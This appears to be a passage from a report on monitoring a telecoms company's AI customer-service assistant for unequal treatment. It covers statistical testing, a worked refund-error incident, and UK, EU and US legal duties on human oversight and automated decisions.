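Suppose the telecoms company receives 5,000 refund requests a month, and group B makes 10 per cent of them. Because the other group is much larger, the company needs only about 860 requests from group B to detect the five-point gap, instead of 1,530, but collecting them still takes nearly two months. If group B makes 2 per cent of the requests, the company needs about 790, which take eight months to collect. The company may change the assistant several times in that period.

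Paired tests are especially useful for small groups, since the company can send 1,000 requests with names from a group that makes only 20 real requests a month. People from that group should check that the names and wording are realistic. For a very small group, talking to the customers and reading all their conversations may reveal more than a statistical test.

Some problems affect only people with a certain combination of characteristics. Suppose the assistant gives vouchers to 60 per cent of men who write in Turkish and of women who write in English, but to only 40 per cent of women who write in Turkish and of men who write in English. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 50 per cent for men, for women and for each language, so comparing one characteristic at a time would show no difference.

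Combining characteristics such as sex, age and language quickly creates many small groups. Two sexes, four age bands and five languages make 40 groups, each averaging 125 refund requests a month. If the company compares each group with all other customers at the 5 per cent significance level, it should expect about two false findings even if the assistant treats everyone equally. The chance of at least one is about 87 per cent if the comparisons are independent.

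The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, a finding counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 800 tests. The voucher result, which chance would produce about once in 200 tests, would no longer count. The correction avoids nearly all false findings but misses many real gaps.

Harvey and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Analysts rank the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. With 40 comparisons and a 5 per cent limit, they compare the smallest p-value with 0.00125, the second smallest with 0.0025, and so on, adding 0.00125 each time. They find the largest p-value that is within its limit and accept that result and all those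 with smaller p-values. The voucher result, with a p-value of about 0.004, would count if it were the fourth smallest, since the fourth limit is 0.005.

If analysts search 40 groups and report only the one striking gap they find, nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to chance. The company can reduce this problem by choosing a few important comparisons in advance and treating any other gaps as leads to test on new requests.

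### When the company doesn't know who its customers are

A telecoms company usually knows its customers' names and addresses but not their ethnicity or religion. It can compare the replies given to customers who write in different languages, or with and without spelling mistakes, because the conversations contain that information. For other characteristics, it has to ask people, guess, or use testers. Each option has privacy drawbacks and its own sources of error.

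Voluntary disclosure is the most respectful option, because customers decide what to share. The company might send a short survey after a refund decision and explain why it is asking. But some people will reasonably worry that their answers could leak or affect their service, and people who have been treated badly before may be the least willing to reply. If one customer in ten answers, a group that makes 10 per cent of refund requests provides about 50 usable cases a month. Collecting the 860 cases needed to detect a five-point gap would then take 17 months. The company should store the answers separately from customer accounts, block the assistant's access to them, and publish no figures for very small groups.

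Guessing a customer's background from a name or postcode covers far more people, but gives them a sensitive label without asking. Many of the labels will be wrong, for instance when people take a spouse's surname or live in mixed districts. These mistakes also shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups have true approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent, and 20 per cent of the customers given each label belong to the other group. The measured rates will then be 59 and 56 per cent. Detecting this three-point gap takes about 4,260 conversations per group, compared with 1,530 for the true five-point gap.

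The errors matter less if the company wants to know how the name itself affects the assistant's replies, because the assistant receives the customer's name and not their background. A company that uses such labels can calculate them for one analysis, report only totals, and delete them afterwards. This reduces the risk of misuse, but customers may still object that nobody asked them.

Using outside testers avoids the need to label customers, because the testers agree to take part and describe themselves. Harvey and colleagues regard requests written by real speakers of each dialect as the best test material, though they acknowledge the cost. Testers don't need access to the model's inner workings. Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's assistant through its ordinary app, using a new account and clearing the chat history after each question. Outside testers can also publish what they find,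 although the company doesn't have to respond.

Testing a telecoms assistant from outside is harder, because many questions require a real contract and fault. Testers who use their own accounts share personal conversations with the company and perhaps the organisers, so they need to know who will keep those conversations and for how long. Testers could instead use a copy of the assistant. Harvey and colleagues built one from another model and a set of instructions said to come from Amazon's assistant. The copy matched Amazon's assistant more than 90 per cent of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification, but it had no access to product data, so the team couldn't use it to check whether answers were correct. A copy of a telecoms assistant would have the same limitation if it lacked the company's customer records.

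### What people have to decide

Software can run these comparisons every night, but people have to choose what it compares. Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, show how much depends on that choice. They propose a monitor for an employee who oversees an AI that scores university applicants. For each real applicant, the monitor searches for similar invented applicants whom the AI would score very differently. The employee needs invented cases because she can't count on a suitable real applicant having applied. The monitor raises a concern when it finds a case that breaks this rule:

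difference between the two scores ≤ f(difference between the two applicants)

People have to decide how to measure both differences and choose the function f, which sets the largest acceptable difference in scores for a given difference between applicants. Baum and colleagues call these choices a "fairness contract". For the telecoms company, the contract might allow a larger voucher when a fault lasts twice as long, but no change in the voucher when only the customer's name changes.

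A monitor like this could give a reviewer a comparison she can't get from a single draft, but it works best for a system that produces a steady score. If Emma's name leads to a voucher 50 per cent of the time and Samira's 40 per cent, detecting the difference for that one request would take about 385 replies under each name. Spreading the replies over many requests in an ordinary paired test would be more practical.

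A company that compares only the refunds each customer group receives won't notice if one group has to send more receipts or wait longer to reach a person. Analysts should compare the effort required of customers as well as what they receive. They should also consult the people affected, who may know of problems that nobody at the company has thought to measure.

The company also needs a benchmark. If its human staff used to give vouchers to 50 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, an assistant that reproduces those rates preserves the existing inequality without adding to it. Baum and colleagues describe a distinction from legal research between fairness measures that take past results as the standard and those that require an explicit choice about which differences are acceptable. For goodwill vouchers, past practice is a poor standard unless someone can justify the old gap.

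People also have to judge whether a gap has a good reason. Baum and colleagues argue that software can't settle this, because two similar cases may differ in a way that justifies different treatment. In the return-period example, the assistant applied the same rule to everyone, but an analyst should still ask why group B's customers wrote later. If the company's repair instructions exist only in English, these customers may have spent the return period trying to get help. The assistant's decisions would then be consistent, but the service as a whole would still put them at a disadvantage.

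People must check the automated screen's accuracy separately for each group. Suppose 5 per cent of answers in English and 6 per cent of those in Turkish are wrong, and the screen catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers in English but only 60 per cent of those in Turkish. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 4 per cent of the English answers and 3.6 per cent of the Turkish ones, so the Turkish service looks better even though it is worse. To correct this, people who read Turkish well and know the company's refund rules need to label a random sample of Turkish conversations, including ones the screen didn't flag.

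## Who acts on what monitoring finds, and what does the law require?

A gap in treatment remains until someone with the power to fix it acts. Suppose the telecoms company compares refund decisions by language every quarter. In June it finds that since March the assistant has approved 60 per cent of requests written in English and 50 per cent of those written in Turkish, a difference too large to be due to chance. The assistant handles 5,000 refund requests a month, 500 of them in Turkish, and the company has let it refuse refunds without pre-send review.

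### From the alert to the refunds

The alert goes to one named person, the head of service quality, or to her deputy on her days off. In a shared inbox, it could wait for weeks while each recipient assumed someone else was handling it. The manager whose budget pays for refunds shouldn't be responsible for the alert, because that manager has a reason to doubt that the gap is real.

She first confirms that the gap is real. An analyst rules out logging errors and duplicate requests, and a colleague who reads Turkish checks 50 of the refused requests against the refund rules. At five minutes each, this takes him about four hours. He finds ten refusals that the rules don't support, all for routers bought between 15 and 30 days earlier.

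Before anyone knows the cause of the gap, she has the software send every proposed refusal in Turkish to staff. They review about 250 cases a month, which takes 21 hours, while approvals still go out automatically. If the gap turns out to have an innocent explanation, the company has lost a little staff time and some customers have waited a day. Waiting for the engineers to explain the gap first would mean about 12 more customers a week get a wrong refusal.

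An engineer then traces the cause using the log, which records the documents the assistant used for each reply. For all ten wrong refusals, it used the same outdated page. On 1 March the company extended its return period from 14 to 30 days, but nobody updated the Turkish version of the rules. The engineer sends the assistant identical requests in both languages, replaces the page, and sends them again to check that the difference disappears. Staff who take over the refusals must also work from the current rules, because with the old Turkish page they would have approved every wrong refusal.

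Replacing the page takes minutes, but the owner has staff handle refusals until the assistant passes a retest. If it answers 300 varied requests in Turkish without a mistake, she can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such requests is below about 1 per cent. The test should also cover other translated pages, because whatever let one page go out of date has probably affected others.

Finally, the company looks for the customers it has already harmed. A search for refund requests in Turkish that were refused between 15 and 30 days after purchase finds 150 since 1 March. The company pays these customers without making them apply again, at a cost of €12,000 if the average refund is €80. Other customers asked whether they could still return a router, were told they couldn't, and never requested a refund. The analyst finds them by searching for replies that mention the 14-day period,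 and the company writes to them in Turkish to invite claims. The company should also ask a lawyer whether the error was indirect discrimination, because most people who write in Turkish share an ethnic origin.

| Step | Authority the owner needs | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the gap | To call on an analyst and a Turkish speaker at once | A day | The refused requests and the current rules |
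| Send refusals to staff | To change the routing without the product team's consent | Minutes, then 21 staff hours a month | Which requests to divert |
| Trace the cause | To get records from engineers and suppliers | A few days | The documents and software versions behind each reply |
| Fix and retest | To keep automatic refusals switched off | A few days | Test requests with known correct answers |
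| Search and compensate | To spend money and write to customers | A few weeks | Logs that go back to before the fault began |

If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, it could still fix the page but could no longer find most of the 150 customers.

### How the procedure becomes a formality

Oversight can be much weaker under the same organisation chart if the head of service quality can only recommend changes to a product team that has a target for automated conversations. She can report the same problem every quarter without getting it fixed. The EDPS gives a British example from 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

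Formal power isn't always enough either. According to the EDPS, people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. The telecoms company can reduce that fear by agreeing beforehand that nobody will criticise the owner for a short pause that turns out to be unnecessary. It can also set deadlines after which the software acts without her. For example, the software could divert refusals to staff if nobody has responded to an alert within two working days.

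The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, warns in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a company may end up breaking the law if it is slow to address problems with an AI agent. In one example, an agent that processes refunds sometimes ignores the company's extended returns policy, which is nearly the same fault as in the Turkish example. The CMA says the company should quickly correct the agent's instructions or workflow, and that speed matters most when the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

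The CMA also tells companies to have "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent's decisions are correct. In its refund example, the CMA asks only that someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges with customers, which this report calls monitoring. A company that reads the phrase alone could therefore mistake it for a call for pre-send review.

### The company answers for its chatbot's words

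A company that corrects its chatbot may still owe something to the people it has already misled. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline had noted the chatbot's fault but refused the refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

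Moffatt bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. The tribunal calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded the $650.88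 the customer had overpaid, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The decision therefore doesn't make a company liable for every false reply. Good records of testing and monitoring might help a company show that it took reasonable care, but they could also count against it if it knew of a fault and left it in place. The tribunal didn't discuss how much monitoring would have been enough, and Air Canada gave it no information about the kind of chatbot involved. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

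Britain's CMA similarly holds a business responsible for an AI agent just as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

### When does UK law treat a decision as automated?

Most faulty replies in customer service give wrong information, as happened to Moffatt. Data protection law adds stricter rules when a system makes an important decision about a person. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February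 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

They cover decisions that are both significant and solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree, and solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define those words further, but ministers can do so in regulations that Parliament must approve.

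For now, the most detailed interpretation comes from a draft that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published on 31 March 2026. One chapter of that draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information. When software only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the person made the decision. At the telecoms company, ordinary software that compares a purchase date with a 30-day limit would probably only be applying a rule, but an assistant that judges whether a customer's account of a broken router is believable would be doing more than that.

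Whether a refusal is significant depends on the customer. A missing €20 voucher will rarely be significant. Cutting off someone's phone and internet probably is, because the ICO lists access to essential private services as a factor to consider. It also lists financial circumstances, so refusing a €180 refund could be significant for a customer with very little money. According to the draft, a company that can't confidently tell which customers a type of decision will seriously affect should apply the safeguards to all decisions of that type.

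### Why sampling doesn't make a decision human

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the information on which the decision rests.

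Human involvement has to happen for each decision, before the company applies it to the customer. Suppose the assistant refuses 2,000 refunds in a month, all of them significant decisions, and an experienced reviewer carefully reads 100 of them the following week. All 2,000 decisions are solely automated, however good the monitoring is, because 1,900 had no human involvement and the customers in the other 100 had already received their refusals when she read them. In the ICO's view, designing the system or writing its refund rules doesn't count as involvement, since that work takes place long before any decision about a particular customer.

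Pre-send review can fail the same test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers who used software to score job applicants. Most believed the software only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But managers often concentrated on the high scorers and barely looked at the rest. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated even though a manager submitted them, while a green candidate in the same process may get a properly human decision.

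The evidence comes from hiring, but people reviewing a queue of draft replies could fall into the same habit. A reviewer at the telecoms company might study the large refunds the assistant proposes, because a mistake there costs money, and approve the refusals with little checking, even though those are the decisions where customers most need her attention. The ICO asks organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. A record that showed only when the reviewer clicked would be little help if a customer complained.

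Companies are still working from a draft of the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, and *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in 2026. It doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". The draft's introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), says the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that a call for evidence about AI agents, open until 20 November, will also inform the code, and that the ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law.

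### The safeguards for automated decisions

The telecoms company may still let the assistant make significant decisions alone, but Article 22C then requires the company to tell customers about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The first of these could have exposed the error in the Turkish example. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that a general privacy notice isn't enough and that the company has to explain the particular outcome. If the reply says "you bought your router 20 days ago and our return period is 14 days" instead of just "we can't refund your router", the customer can compare the 14 days with the 30 days on her receipt.

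Human intervention happens after a decision, when a customer asks for a person to review the case and that person can change the result. It is separate from the human involvement that keeps a decision outside these rules. The ICO says that spot checks don't meet this requirement because the company starts them, rather than the customer. The reviewer needs the information the system used and any new evidence from the customer. The company must respond within a month, with up to two more months for complex or multiple requests.

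The ICO also recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may indicate a faulty system. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 refused customers ask for a review and staff reverse 30 of the refusals. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean half of all refusals were wrong, because customers with a strong case are more likely to object. Few reversals, like few complaints, don't prove that the system is accurate.

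Article 22B sets tighter limits on automated decisions that rest even partly on specially protected information, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The company needs either the customer's explicit consent to the use of the data, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary. This could affect a telecoms assistant that decides on payment plans. If a customer says she is behind with her bills because she has cancer, and the assistant takes that into account, it is using health data. Having a person decide such cases would be simpler and probably kinder.

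EU law remains more restrictive. Article 22 of the EU GDPR generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links that article to an €825 million fine for Uber.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The main human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most customer-service chatbots aren't in that class, because answering questions about bills or deliveries isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, sort emergency calls, or decide for a public authority who is eligible for essential benefits. A city's housing benefit chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk if it only explains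 how to apply, but probably is if it works out whether the applicant qualifies.

A telecoms company could use a high-risk system without noticing. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers an assistant that assesses whether a customer is creditworthy enough to buy a phone in instalments. It also covers software that infers callers' emotions from their voices, which some call centres use. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

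Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

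These duties resemble the response to the refund gap, especially in requiring authority and logs. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or the number of outputs people must read. An organisation could appoint trained overseers, give them a working stop button, and still not know whether they notice errors.

The duties also don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the postponement didn't cover the rules for chatbots in Article 50.

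Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that customers must learn this at the start of the first interaction. The only general exception is when a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, and the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

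The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) accompany the article but aren't binding. They count an organisation as a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name. The telecoms company therefore can't assume that the duty falls on whoever supplied the underlying model.

Article 50's duty to notify customers covers only direct contact between the AI and the customer. The European Commission excludes communication through a human intermediary, so the duty doesn't cover replies that an employee sends from an AI draft. A customer may therefore get no notice even if the employee only glanced at the draft before approving it. The Commission is stricter about a separate exemption for published text on matters of public interest. For that exemption, human review requires someone who knows the subject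 to examine the substance deliberately, and a spelling check isn't enough. Companies could sensibly apply the same standard to drafted replies, though Article 50 doesn't require it.

### Review by sample in American finance

Financial regulators faced the choice between checking every message and checking a sample long before chatbots. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, requires a qualified manager to approve most material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For letters and emails to fewer people, brokers can decide how much to review based on the risk. Under FINRA's supervision rule, just opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it.

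In 2024, FINRA reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Under those rules, how much checking a text needs depends partly on the size of its audience. Chatbot replies are hard to classify this way, because each goes to one person but thousands of people may receive nearly the same one. The principle is still useful for the telecoms company. A standard paragraph about cancellation fees deserves approval in advance, even if nobody can approve each conversation in which it appears.

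### Does oversight shift blame to powerless staff?

Ben Green objects to the way laws rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight that most of them expect. He argued that requiring it anyway makes faulty systems look safe enough to use and lets the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility, because they can always blame an employee for missing a mistake. The EDPS also warns against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

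Green wrote about governments, but his first point fits the experiments in which physicians missed most errors in drafted replies and professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. His second point applies to the telecoms reviewer who has fifteen seconds per draft. If she approves a wrongful refusal, her manager can call it human error without changing anything.

Customers and regulators will usually pursue the company rather than the reviewer. In *Moffatt*, the airline had to pay. The CMA holds the business responsible, and the European Commission (2026) says that employees who use an AI system under their employer's instructions aren't separate deployers. None of this prevents a company from disciplining the reviewer or resolves Green's complaint that a nominal check can make a bad system acceptable.

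Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the public body that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the body should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. A private company has no comparable public process, but its board could demand the same evidence. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of planted errors, the board should decide whether the assistant is acceptable if 40 per cent of its errors reach customers.

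Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he compares them to officials in a democracy, whose power is limited because nobody can assume they will use it well. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms, having them decide collectively, and opening their work to outside scrutiny. At the telecoms company, this could mean that two people decide whether a refund gap is real, the person responsible for alerts changes every two years, and an auditor checks dismissed alerts. These measures cost money and can slow the response, so the company should still let one person divert refusals to staff immediately, before the collective decision.

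Both approaches depend on knowing how well overseers perform, which is difficult to test, as Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum discuss in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025). Checklists take little effort, but oversight can pass one and still not work. Tests with real overseers are more informative, but they take a lot of effort, and their results may not hold in other settings.

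Customer service is one of the easier places to run such tests, because faults are easy to invent and there are many cases. The company could test the whole response, besides planting wrong drafts among those that reviewers read. Once or twice a year, an auditor could add an artificial refund gap to the monitoring data and record how long it takes until someone confirms it and orders that refusals go to staff. If nobody reads the alert for three weeks, the company has found a problem that training certificates would not have revealed. It should use the result to change workloads and authority. Punishing the person who missed the alert would be an example of what Green warned about.
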